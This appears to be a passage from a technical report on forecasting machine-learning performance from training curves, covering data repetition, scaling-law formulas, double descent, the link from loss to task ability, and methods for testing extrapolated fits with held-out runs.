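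| Training, in passes' worth of data | Effective data | Excess loss, all data fresh | Excess loss, data repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.707 | 0.713 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 0.500 | 0.519 |
| 8 | 6.6 | 0.354 | 0.389 |
| 16 | 10.5 | 0.250 | 0.309 |
| 32 | 14.1 | 0.177 | 0.266 |
| 64 | 15.8 | 0.125 | 0.252 |

A power law fitted to the repeated-data results at epochs 1 and 4 has an exponent of −0.47, close to the data exponent of −0.5. Extrapolating it to epoch 64 gives an excess loss of 0.139, a little over half the true value of 0.252. A power law fitted to the results at epochs 16 and 64 has an exponent of −0.15. An analyst who mistook this for the data exponent would badly underestimate the value of new data.

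The measurements suggest that data repeated for a few epochs is nearly as useful as fresh data. Muennighoff and colleagues trained an 8.7-billion-parameter model for four epochs on 44 billion tokens, and its final validation loss was only 0.5 per cent higher than that of a model trained for one epoch on 178 billion tokens. Beyond about 16 epochs, the returns from repeating data diminished very quickly.

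The value of R* does not carry over to other kinds of model. Over Kim's range, the formula implies that going from 50 to 200 epochs is equivalent to having only 4 per cent more data. Yet under HyperbolicLR, the fitted loss of Kim's time-series network fell by a factor of 54 over that range. Deeper learning-rate decay may explain much of that fall, but an analyst would still have to measure R* again for such a network.

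### Separate terms for size, training and data

In Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, repeated examples are a weaker form of fresh ones and share their exponent. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, give total examples and distinct examples an exponent each:

L = E + (L₀ − E) h / (1 + h)

h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c N^γ/D^δ

N is the number of parameters, E is the floor and L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. With ten equally likely classes, for example, L₀ is ln 10, or about 2.30. The quantity h adds up three reasons for a model to do worse than the floor:

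- Undercapacity, a/N^α, is the cost of having too few parameters. It stays constant as epochs grow.
- Undertraining, b/T^β, is the cost of too little training. It falls with every epoch, whether the examples are new or repeated.
- Overfitting, c N^γ/D^δ, is the cost of having too few distinct examples for the model's size. It also stays constant as epochs grow.

The loss in a long run therefore levels off at a value set by the first and third terms, and its early slope depends mostly on the second. Bryant and Liu fitted the formula to four sets of their own runs. The next table gives 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

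| Task | Exponent for total examples, β | Exponent for distinct examples, δ |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.23 (1.11 to 1.74) | 0.58 (0.58 to 0.59) |
| Photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 1.31 (0.90 to 1.79) | 1.22 (1.10 to 1.37) |
| Fluid flow through porous material | 0.67 (0.56 to 0.78) | 0.68 (0.66 to 0.70) |
| Simple children's stories | 0.58 (0.52 to 0.70) | 0.48 (0.46 to 0.51) |

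The two exponents differ clearly on the digits and slightly on the stories, but may be equal on the other two tasks. Even equal exponents would not make an extra epoch as useful as extra data, because the two terms can have very different sizes. At the centre of the digit experiments, a network with about 600,000 parameters was trained on 515 distinct images, roughly 116 times each. The fitted undertraining term there is 0.003 and the overfitting term is 0.383. By the formula, doubling the number of epochs would lower the loss by about 0.3 per cent, while doubling the number of distinct images, with the same total amount of training, would lower it by about 24 per cent.

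Bryant and Liu define L as the lowest validation loss reached during a run, reasoning that a developer would stop there. Their digit experiments follow this definition, but in the other three they recorded the loss at the end of a run, after a short learning-rate decay. The lowest loss so far can never rise, so the definition matters when comparing the formula with a curve of final losses. The overfitting term describes how low the best checkpoint can get, not how the validation loss climbs afterwards.

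A larger model lowers the undercapacity term but raises the overfitting term, so for a given data set there is a size beyond which even unlimited training gives a worse result. For the full 60,000 digit images, that size was about 250,000 parameters. One model's curve over epochs cannot show whether the model is above or below the best size. The slope over training is also very different from the slope over size. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent for training steps was about ten times their exponent for parameters.

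To test the formula, Bryant and Liu held out the runs with the most compute or the most distinct data and predicted them from the rest. On their four sets of runs and five published ones, the formula had the lowest error in 16 of 18 comparisons with five other formulas. One exception was predicting the runs with the most compute on the children's stories, where models saw the text up to 5,000 times. Its typical error there was about 20 per cent, compared with about 8 per cent for Muennighoff and colleagues' formula. Separate terms describe the problem better, but which formula forecasts better still depends on the task.

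### Curves that turn

With enough repetition, the loss may rise. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that when models with 300 million parameters were trained on 200 million tokens, more epochs lowered the loss at first and then raised it. The effective-data formula cannot produce such a rise, because D′ always grows with repetition. Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledge that their formula leaves out harm from excess epochs and that it predicted far too low a final loss for failing runs, such as those lasting 44 epochs. According to *Pre-training under infinite compute*, they also removed most of the overfitted runs before fitting. R* = 15 therefore describes runs in which repetition mostly did no harm.

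Over epochs, test error can also fall while the model learns, rise while it overfits, and later fall again, which is even harder to anticipate. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) credits Nakkiran and colleagues (2019) with first reporting this pattern, known as epoch-wise double descent.

Researchers usually demonstrate double descent over epochs by deliberately giving some training images wrong labels. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) shows the effect in networks trained for up to 4,000 epochs on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with 15 per cent of the labels wrong. In *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation*, where 20 per cent of the labels were wrong, wide networks went through both descents, but the test error of narrow ones had not come back down after 4,000 epochs.

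*Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics* (2021) recounts Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation that a model's effective complexity, roughly the number of examples its training procedure can fit almost perfectly, grows with training time. The error tends to peak when the model can only just fit its training set, including the wrong labels, and it can fall again once the model has capacity to spare. On this account, training for longer resembles using a larger model. That links epochs to model size, but the link concerns where the error peaks and gives no way to convert an exponent for one into an exponent for the other.

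A single power law can't represent overfitting or double descent because it never changes direction. The sum of a falling and a rising power law has one turning point, so it can represent overfitting but not double descent. Caballero and colleagues' broken power law can represent several turning points if the data already contain them.

Stopping early avoids the rise, but it would also hide a second descent because the run would end before reaching it. A developer cannot tell from the first few hundred epochs of a smooth curve which of these shapes will follow. Kim's longest run was a twentieth as long as the runs in these experiments, and nobody knows whether Kim's curves would have changed direction with longer training.

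### Recovering a data exponent from training curves

*Implicit Bias Produces Neural Scaling Laws in Learning Curves* (D'Amico, Bocchi and Negri, 2025) provides the best evidence that training curves and data scaling are connected. "Implicit bias" is the tendency of a training method to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. D'Amico and colleagues begin with the perceptron, a single-layer network, trained with logistic loss. Its weights keep growing during training, and theory predicts its test error fairly well from the size of the weights alone. They therefore plot the error against this size, λ, instead of against epochs.

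Two power laws appear. Early in training, the test error ε falls with λ in the same way whatever the number of training examples, P:

ε = k₁ λ^(−γ₁) + q₁

The weight size at which the error is lowest grows with the number of examples:

λ_opt = k₂ P^(γ₂) + q₂

When the constants q₁ and q₂ are small enough to ignore, putting the second formula into the first gives

lowest error ∝ P^(−γ₁γ₂)

The data exponent is thus the product of two exponents measured on training curves. One step needs more support, because the error reaches its minimum after the curve has left the early power law, and the first formula no longer holds there. D'Amico and colleagues argue that, for large P, all the curves have the same shape. Dividing each curve's error by its minimum, and its λ by λ_opt, makes the curves coincide, so the early part and the minimum must shift together as P grows. For a perceptron whose weights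 have a fixed size, theory gives γ₁ = 1/2 and γ₂ = 1, and their product matches the known data exponent of 1/2.

They then tested the relation on three kinds of deep network: a simple convolutional network (CNN), a ResNet (which adds shortcuts between layers), and a vision transformer (ViT). They replaced λ with spectral complexity, a measure of how strongly the layers together can amplify an input. The measured exponent in the table comes from fitting the lowest error directly against the number of images.

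| Network | Data set | γ₁ | γ₂ | Predicted exponent, γ₁γ₂ | Measured exponent | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | MNIST | 0.59 | 1.01 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| CNN | CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 1.32 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| CNN | CIFAR-100 | 0.112 | 1.44 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| ResNet | MNIST | 1.15 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.53 | 1.01 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| ResNet | CIFAR-100 | 0.31 | 1.03 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
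| ViT | MNIST | 0.139 | 3.41 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| ViT | CIFAR-10 | 0.0124 | 18.4 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| ViT | CIFAR-100 | 0.0068 | 21 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

The agreement is good, with six of the nine predictions within the stated uncertainty. The largest miss, for the ResNet on MNIST, is 0.12, which is one and a half times the uncertainty. The miss for the transformer on MNIST is smaller, at 0.07, but is a little over twice its uncertainty. The predictions also follow the large differences between tasks, with values ranging from about 0.6 down to 0.14.

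But the slope along a training curve, γ₁, does not predict the data exponent by itself. For the transformer on CIFAR-10, γ₁ is 0.0124 and the measured data exponent is 0.21, about 17 times as large. The missing factor is γ₂, which an analyst can measure only by training on data sets of many sizes, and those same runs would let the analyst fit the data exponent directly. Both slopes also depend on the optimizer. When D'Amico and colleagues changed the CNN's optimizer, γ₁ rose and γ₂ fell, but their product still agreed with the measured exponent.

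The relation also fails if epochs replace λ. For a CNN on MNIST, the curves for different amounts of data did not coincide when plotted against epochs, because spectral complexity does not grow in simple proportion to training time. Four other measures of weight size gave products that did not match the measured exponents. The result therefore does not cover a fit over epochs, like Kim's.

The tests covered only image classification, with networks of fixed size trained for 500 or 1,000 epochs. The main experiments did not use weight decay. In nine further tests with weight decay, all on CIFAR-10, one ResNet had a predicted exponent of 0.27 and a measured exponent of 0.53, a difference of nearly three times the uncertainty. All the exponents for a given network and data set come from the same collection of runs, so the comparison checks whether the laws are consistent with one another but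 does not forecast results on data sets larger than those in the fit. D'Amico and colleagues suggest that the shape of a curve from a small data set could predict the shape for a larger one, but say this would need extensive validation.

### From loss to ability

Even a correct forecast of a language model's loss is only a forecast of how well it will predict text. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, studied how this loss relates to performance on specific tasks. They trained 528 models on six collections of text and code, and scored them on multiple-choice questions by the loss on the correct answer. The relation had the form

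task loss = K (L − E)^κ + E_task

where L is the loss on the training collection, E is its floor and E_task is the floor for the task. Predictions held up well for models trained with 20 times the largest amount of compute in the fit. For many tasks κ was below 1, which means that each further reduction in L brought a larger reduction in task loss. Models trained on ordinary web text showed the opposite pattern on computer code, where the gains shrank as L fell.

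In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) used more than 6,000 saved models to study what changes this relation. The training data had a substantial effect, the architecture had little, and model size, learning-rate schedule and other optimizer settings had almost none. So two models trained on the same data to the same loss do about equally well on other tasks.

In one of their comparisons, a Llama model and a Mamba model, which have very different architectures, were trained on the same dataset. Both reached an average validation loss of 3.41, and their average task losses were 4.68 and 4.70. In another, two Mamba models trained on different datasets had almost equal validation losses, 3.61 and 3.63, but task losses of 4.75 and 3.88.

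This is encouraging for training curves, since a run keeps its data fixed and its saved models lie on a single curve of task loss against validation loss. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not study heavy repetition, and they measured task loss, which can improve without any visible gain in ability. A Mamba model's loss on one set of science questions followed the fitted curve closely while its accuracy never rose above chance. Lourie and colleagues made a similar check with accuracy in the 2026 study of small models described earlier, and found that on several tasks, models with two different placements of the normalization layers followed the same trend of accuracy against loss.

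Knowing that models with equal losses have equal abilities does not tell a forecaster which abilities a lower loss will bring. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 (39 per cent). On the other 28, as the loss fell, performance got worse, changed direction, jumped suddenly, was noisy or showed no trend. "Predictable" here means that a simple formula fitted the results closely, which is a weaker test than forecasting new results.

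The 39 per cent depends on the experimental setup as well as the tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared results on ten of the tasks with those from a second study and show three whose trends differed. Results on a set of common-sense questions followed a clean law in one study and changed direction in the other, which used fewer answer choices. Results on a set of yes-or-no questions showed no trend in the study whose models covered too narrow a range of losses. Changing the validation text could also reverse which of two training collections appeared better for a task.

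The earlier study, *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), proposed a law for average performance over many tasks and left predicting performance on individual tasks to future work. Averaging can hide tasks on which performance changes irregularly, so a reliable forecast of the average does not show that a model will acquire any particular ability.

### What a forecast of a future system would need

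Predicting a later system's abilities from one run's training curve involves several steps, each of which requires its own evidence.

| Step | Evidence needed beyond the curve |
|---|---|
| From the epochs seen so far to the end of the run | Complete runs with a similar schedule and length |
| From repeated examples to more distinct ones | Runs on several sizes of data set |
| From this model to a larger one | Well-tuned runs at several model sizes |
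| From validation loss to task loss | Task results from models trained on the same data |
| From task loss to accuracy | Accuracy at losses close to the forecast one |
| From test scores to practical use | Observations of people using such systems |

The second and third steps are uncertain because they rely on extrapolated scaling laws, and any error in them carries into every later step. The last step is easy to overlook, but *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* describes test performance as only a proxy for what users experience. Many systems are also trained further after the first stage, for example with reinforcement learning, and the curve from the first stage contains no information about the effect of that training.

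Extrapolation is hardest when the training data changes, because new data can alter both the scaling law and the relation between loss and ability. Lourie and colleagues therefore limit their method for small-scale experiments to comparing models trained on the same data. They write that small experiments have only a limited ability to predict large-scale results when the data changes.

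## How should such a fit be tested before anyone relies on it?

The most direct test is to hold out the latest results, fit the curve to the earlier ones, and compare its forecasts with the held-out results. *From Approximation to Emergence* sets the standard as predicting held-out runs at the scale where people will make decisions. An analyst can easily make the test too lenient.

### Decisions to make before fitting

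Before fitting anything, the analyst should write down the metric, the range of epochs, the formula, the results to hold out and the largest error acceptable for the decision. Otherwise, the analyst can later choose whatever makes the fit look good, as when Kim chose the power law for its significance and replaced loss with accuracy for one network.

*Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity* (2026) applied this rule strictly. It predicted the best learning rate and batch size for a 12-billion-parameter language model, and fixed the formula, its constants and the exact predictions before anyone inspected the held-out losses.

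Research usually involves some trial and error, and a result that has influenced a choice can no longer test that choice independently. A third group of results is therefore needed. Lourie and colleagues fitted their scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, used models of 67 and 134 million to choose between methods, and kept the 268-million-parameter models for the final evaluation.

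### Holding out the end of the curve

The held-out results should come from the end of the range, because predicting a missing middle point is much easier. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) left out one model size or input size at a time when fitting the error rates of models that process images and text. Some predicted error rates fell outside 0 to 1, but only when the missing size was the smallest or the largest.

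In a single training run, forecasting the epoch just after the cut-off is too easy a test, because the loss there is nearly the same as the last one in the fit. The analyst should score forecasts well beyond the cut-off. Any smoothing of the fitted losses should exclude epochs after the cut-off, or it will leak held-out results into the fit.

One cut-off can give a good forecast by luck, so the test should use several. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) refitted its law to only the smallest models in a family, varying how many it included, and reported the error on the larger ones each time. The test should check the direction of the errors as well as their size, because if forecasts from every cut-off are too low, the formula probably has the wrong shape.

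The test also has to extrapolate by at least the same ratio as the forecast. Using 200 epochs to forecast performance at 800 is a fourfold extrapolation, so a test that predicts epoch 200 from the first 150 provides little evidence that the forecast will hold. Predicting epoch 200 from the first 50 is a better test, though the curve may still flatten later.

### Baselines, rival formulas and errors

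Comparing the fit with a last-value baseline, which assumes no further change, shows whether the fit predicts any of the remaining improvement. Fitting other formulas to the same early points shows whether a good forecast depends on using a power law. At a minimum, these formulas should include an exponential and a power law with a floor. One study in Viering and Loog's review compared several formulas on curves of performance against dataset size, and the power law with a floor extrapolated best overall.

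An average error can hide larger errors in the region that matters most. *Skaling* held out 112 high-compute language-model runs and grouped them by the ratio of training data to model size. The widely used formula of Hoffmann and colleagues had an average error of about 2.3 per cent overall, but 3.47 per cent in the middle group, which developers would care about most because its ratios were close to the best one.

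Some laws pass a demanding test. *Predict before you train* (2026), a study of models for particle physics, fitted a law to 136 combinations of model size and computing budget, then used it to predict the performance of five models trained afterwards. It reports a largest error of 0.66 per cent, at up to 113 times the largest computing budget in the fit. That law covered both model size and data, and was fitted to far more runs than a typical budget curve.

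### Choosing constants by extrapolation error

Held-out results can also help choose the constants. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai, 2022) argues that an exponent is a valid estimate only if it extrapolates well, however closely its curve fits the observed points.

Their main example is an image model whose error rate they plotted against the number of training examples seen. They fitted power laws with a floor to results up to 500 million examples, fixing the exponent at values from −0.24 to −0.40 and adjusting the other two constants each time. The curves were almost identical over that range. An exponent of −0.24 fitted best, but −0.40 predicted the error rate between one and two billion examples much better.

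They measured the error as

RMSE = √(average of (ln ŷ − ln y)²)

where ŷ is the forecast and y the result. An RMSE of 0.01 corresponds to a miss of about 1 per cent. In their wider comparison, they generally fitted each formula to the first half of a curve's range and scored it on the second half.

The plain power law did badly on five translation models, with an RMSE between 0.17 and 0.26, compared with 0.013 to 0.056 for a power law with a floor. On five language models, adding the floor reduced the error at least ninefold. These forecasts extended only to twice the largest amount of data used in the fit. But on ten noisier curves of scores on language tasks, adding a floor made almost no difference.

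Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also proposed a more flexible formula:

(y − E) / (y₀ − y)^α = b x^c

Here y₀ is the loss of a model that guesses at random, E is the floor, and c is negative. With α = 0, the formula is a power law with a floor. With a larger α, the curve can start flat and bend gradually into a power law, so early results distort the exponent less. This formula extrapolated best on more than 70 per cent of 72 image-classification tasks.

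Held-out results used to choose constants this way cannot also test the fit. The exponent of −0.40 was chosen because it predicted the second billion examples well, so its accuracy there is not independent evidence. A single held-out point can also be a poor guide for making the choice. In *A Meta-Learning Approach to Predicting Performance and Data Requirements*, Jain, Swaminathan and colleagues (2023) studied a curve that bends at first and then becomes straight on log-log axes. They tried choosing the point where it straightens by fitting all but the last of the early results and checking the prediction for the last one. The resulting curve beat the power law in several cases but still fell far short of the curve with the best possible switching point.

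### What published studies report

Most scaling-law papers don't give readers enough information to repeat the fit. Of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, 45 gave a quantified law, but only 28 described how they fitted the curve, 19 released analysis code, and 17 provided the scores or the trained models. Most did not report any meaningful validation. Among those that stated how many points they fitted, the number ranged from four to several hundred, so Kim's four points are at the bottom of the range.

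Li and colleagues give advice on three technical choices, with the warning that no set of rules guarantees a good fit:

- **Starting values.** Most fitting programs end up near where they started, so the analyst should try a dense grid of starting values. Starting from a previously validated law is an alternative, but it limits the answers the program can reach.
- **Fitting loss.** This is the measure of mismatch that the program minimizes. Squared error gives large misses the most weight, and absolute error gives them less. The Huber loss treats small misses like squared error and large ones like absolute error, which limits the influence of outliers. The choice should suit the noise and the spread of the data.
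- **Optimizer.** Most papers use methods designed for nonlinear functions, such as BFGS or its variant L-BFGS. Li and colleagues advise against relying on a grid search alone, or on methods designed for straight lines.

Starting values and the optimizer do not matter when fitting a plain power law in logs, but they do once the analyst adds a floor. Li and colleagues also recommend fitting fewer constants at a time where possible.

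Li and colleagues got less stable fits when they searched for the best learning rate for each model than when they fixed it. But Lourie and colleagues found tuning to be the most important step, with no visible law after trying 4 combinations of settings per model size and an accurate one after 256. The two findings are compatible if a brief search lands at a different distance from the optimum each time, which adds noise. Li and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not fully test it.

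### Leverage

The points in a fit do not affect its forecast equally. For a straight line in logs, the forecast is a weighted sum of the observed values of ln y. The weight of point j, called its leverage, is

hⱼ = 1/n + (u₀ − ū)(uⱼ − ū) / Σ(u − ū)²

where u is ln x, ū is its average over the n points and u₀ is its value at the forecast. If ln y at point j is wrong by ε, the forecast is wrong by hⱼε. The table gives the leverages for Kim's four training lengths.

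| Training length | Leverage on a forecast at 400 epochs | Leverage on a forecast at 2,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | −0.69 | −1.87 |
| 100 | 0.13 | −0.02 |
| 150 | 0.61 | 1.06 |
| 200 | 0.95 | 1.83 |

A 1 per cent error in the 200-epoch loss changes the forecast at 2,000 epochs by 1.8 per cent, while the same error at 100 epochs has almost no effect.

Lourie and colleagues turn leverage into a rule for dividing a computing budget between model sizes. They assume that the error at each size comes from incomplete tuning. After M random trials, the best result is still above the optimum by an amount proportional to M^(−2/γ), where γ is the effective number of settings that matter. Minimizing the sum of these errors, each multiplied by the absolute value of its leverage, gives

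M = (2|h|a / (γλN))^(γ/(γ+2))

where N is the cost of one run, a sets the size of the tuning error, and λ is the same for every size and keeps the total within budget. Sizes with high leverage and cheap runs therefore get the most trials.

Lourie and colleagues give an example that uses four equally spaced sizes to forecast one step beyond the largest. From smallest to largest, the leverages are 1/2, 0, 1/2 and 1, ignoring signs. If a run at each size takes four times as much compute as a run at the size before, the largest size gets about 0.8 times as many runs as the next largest but 3.2 times as much compute. The second size, with a leverage of 0, gets a single run. They have not yet run an experiment planned this way.

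The rule assumes a straight line. A middle point with no leverage barely affects the forecast, but it can show that the curve bends, so an analyst who doubts the formula should measure that point carefully.

Moving seeds between the existing run lengths gains little. Kim's twenty runs per schedule took 2,500 epochs in total. Using those epochs for nine runs of 50 epochs, one of 100, five of 150 and six of 200 would reduce the noise in a 400-epoch forecast by only about 9 per cent, assuming equal proportional scatter at every length.

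### Testing a four-length design

With runs of 50, 100, 150 and 200 epochs, the obvious test is to fit the line to the first three and check its prediction for the fourth. The line has two constants, so three points leave only one degree of freedom for estimating the scatter. The multiplier t for a 95 per cent interval is then 12.7, compared with 4.30 when the line is fitted to all four.

In the earlier worked example, where the true curve is a noiseless power law with a floor of 0.10, the three-point fit predicts a loss of 0.210 at 200 epochs, and the true loss is 0.213. But the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.185 to 0.239, which includes the 150-epoch loss of 0.231, so the fit cannot rule out that improvement stopped after 150 epochs. With scatter like that of Kim's time-series network under HyperbolicLR, the interval would extend by a factor of about 340 in either direction.

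The next table compares this test with an earlier cut-off and with two longer runs. The last column gives the largest standard deviation between seeds at which the miss would still be visible. It assumes five seeds at every length and counts a miss as visible if it is at least two standard errors.

| Lengths in the fit | Held-out length | Forecast | True loss | Miss | Skill score | Spread that hides the miss |
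|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 100 | 200 | 0.207 | 0.213 | −2.8% | 0.87 | 1.3% |
| 50, 100, 150 | 200 | 0.210 | 0.213 | −1.6% | 0.81 | 1.1% |
| 50, 100, 150, 200 | 400 | 0.171 | 0.180 | −5.0% | 0.73 | 3.5% |
| 50, 100, 150, 200 | 800 | 0.138 | 0.157 | −12% | 0.67 | 6.4% |

The plain power law easily beats the last-value baseline in every row, even though it is the wrong formula. Its errors are all in the same direction, which is a warning sign. Within the original range, however, they are so small that modest noise could hide them. Runs of 400 and 800 epochs make the problem much easier to see.

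A wider range of training lengths also helps to locate the floor. The earlier three-point formula works for any three lengths in a constant ratio. With 50, 200 and 800 epochs, a 1 per cent error in the middle loss moves the estimated floor only to 0.091 or 0.108, compared with 0.04 or 0.13 for 50, 100 and 200 epochs.

Training five seeds at each new length would take 6,000 epochs, enough to train twelve more seeds at each of the four old lengths instead. Those extra seeds would measure the same four points more precisely, but the plain power law's forecast for 2,000 epochs would converge to 0.104 as more were added, well below the true 0.136. Adding the new lengths raises the forecast to 0.119 and provides the evidence for switching to a formula with a floor. Even if the power law were correct, the new lengths would reduce the noise in the forecast more than the extra seeds would.

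*Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports that, for language models, the range of ratios of training data to model size needed for a stable fit does not depend on how noisy the measurements are. Reducing noise therefore does not make up for too narrow a range.

Running multiple seeds is still necessary to show whether the fit misses held-out results by more than chance would explain. Reporting the result for every seed, instead of one combined value per length, lets readers check this and see whether any runs failed.

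An analyst can run the 400-epoch models first, refit, and then forecast 800. Jain and colleagues used a similar approach to estimate how much data a model needs, extending each forecast only as far as its estimated uncertainty stayed below a threshold. In one example, a power law overestimated the data needed twelvefold. Their formula overestimated it 1.9-fold in a single step and 1.2-fold in two limited steps.

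For HyperbolicLR, the longer runs also require repeating the short ones so that all of them use the same upper limit U, which must be at least 800. Otherwise the new points would belong to a different curve.
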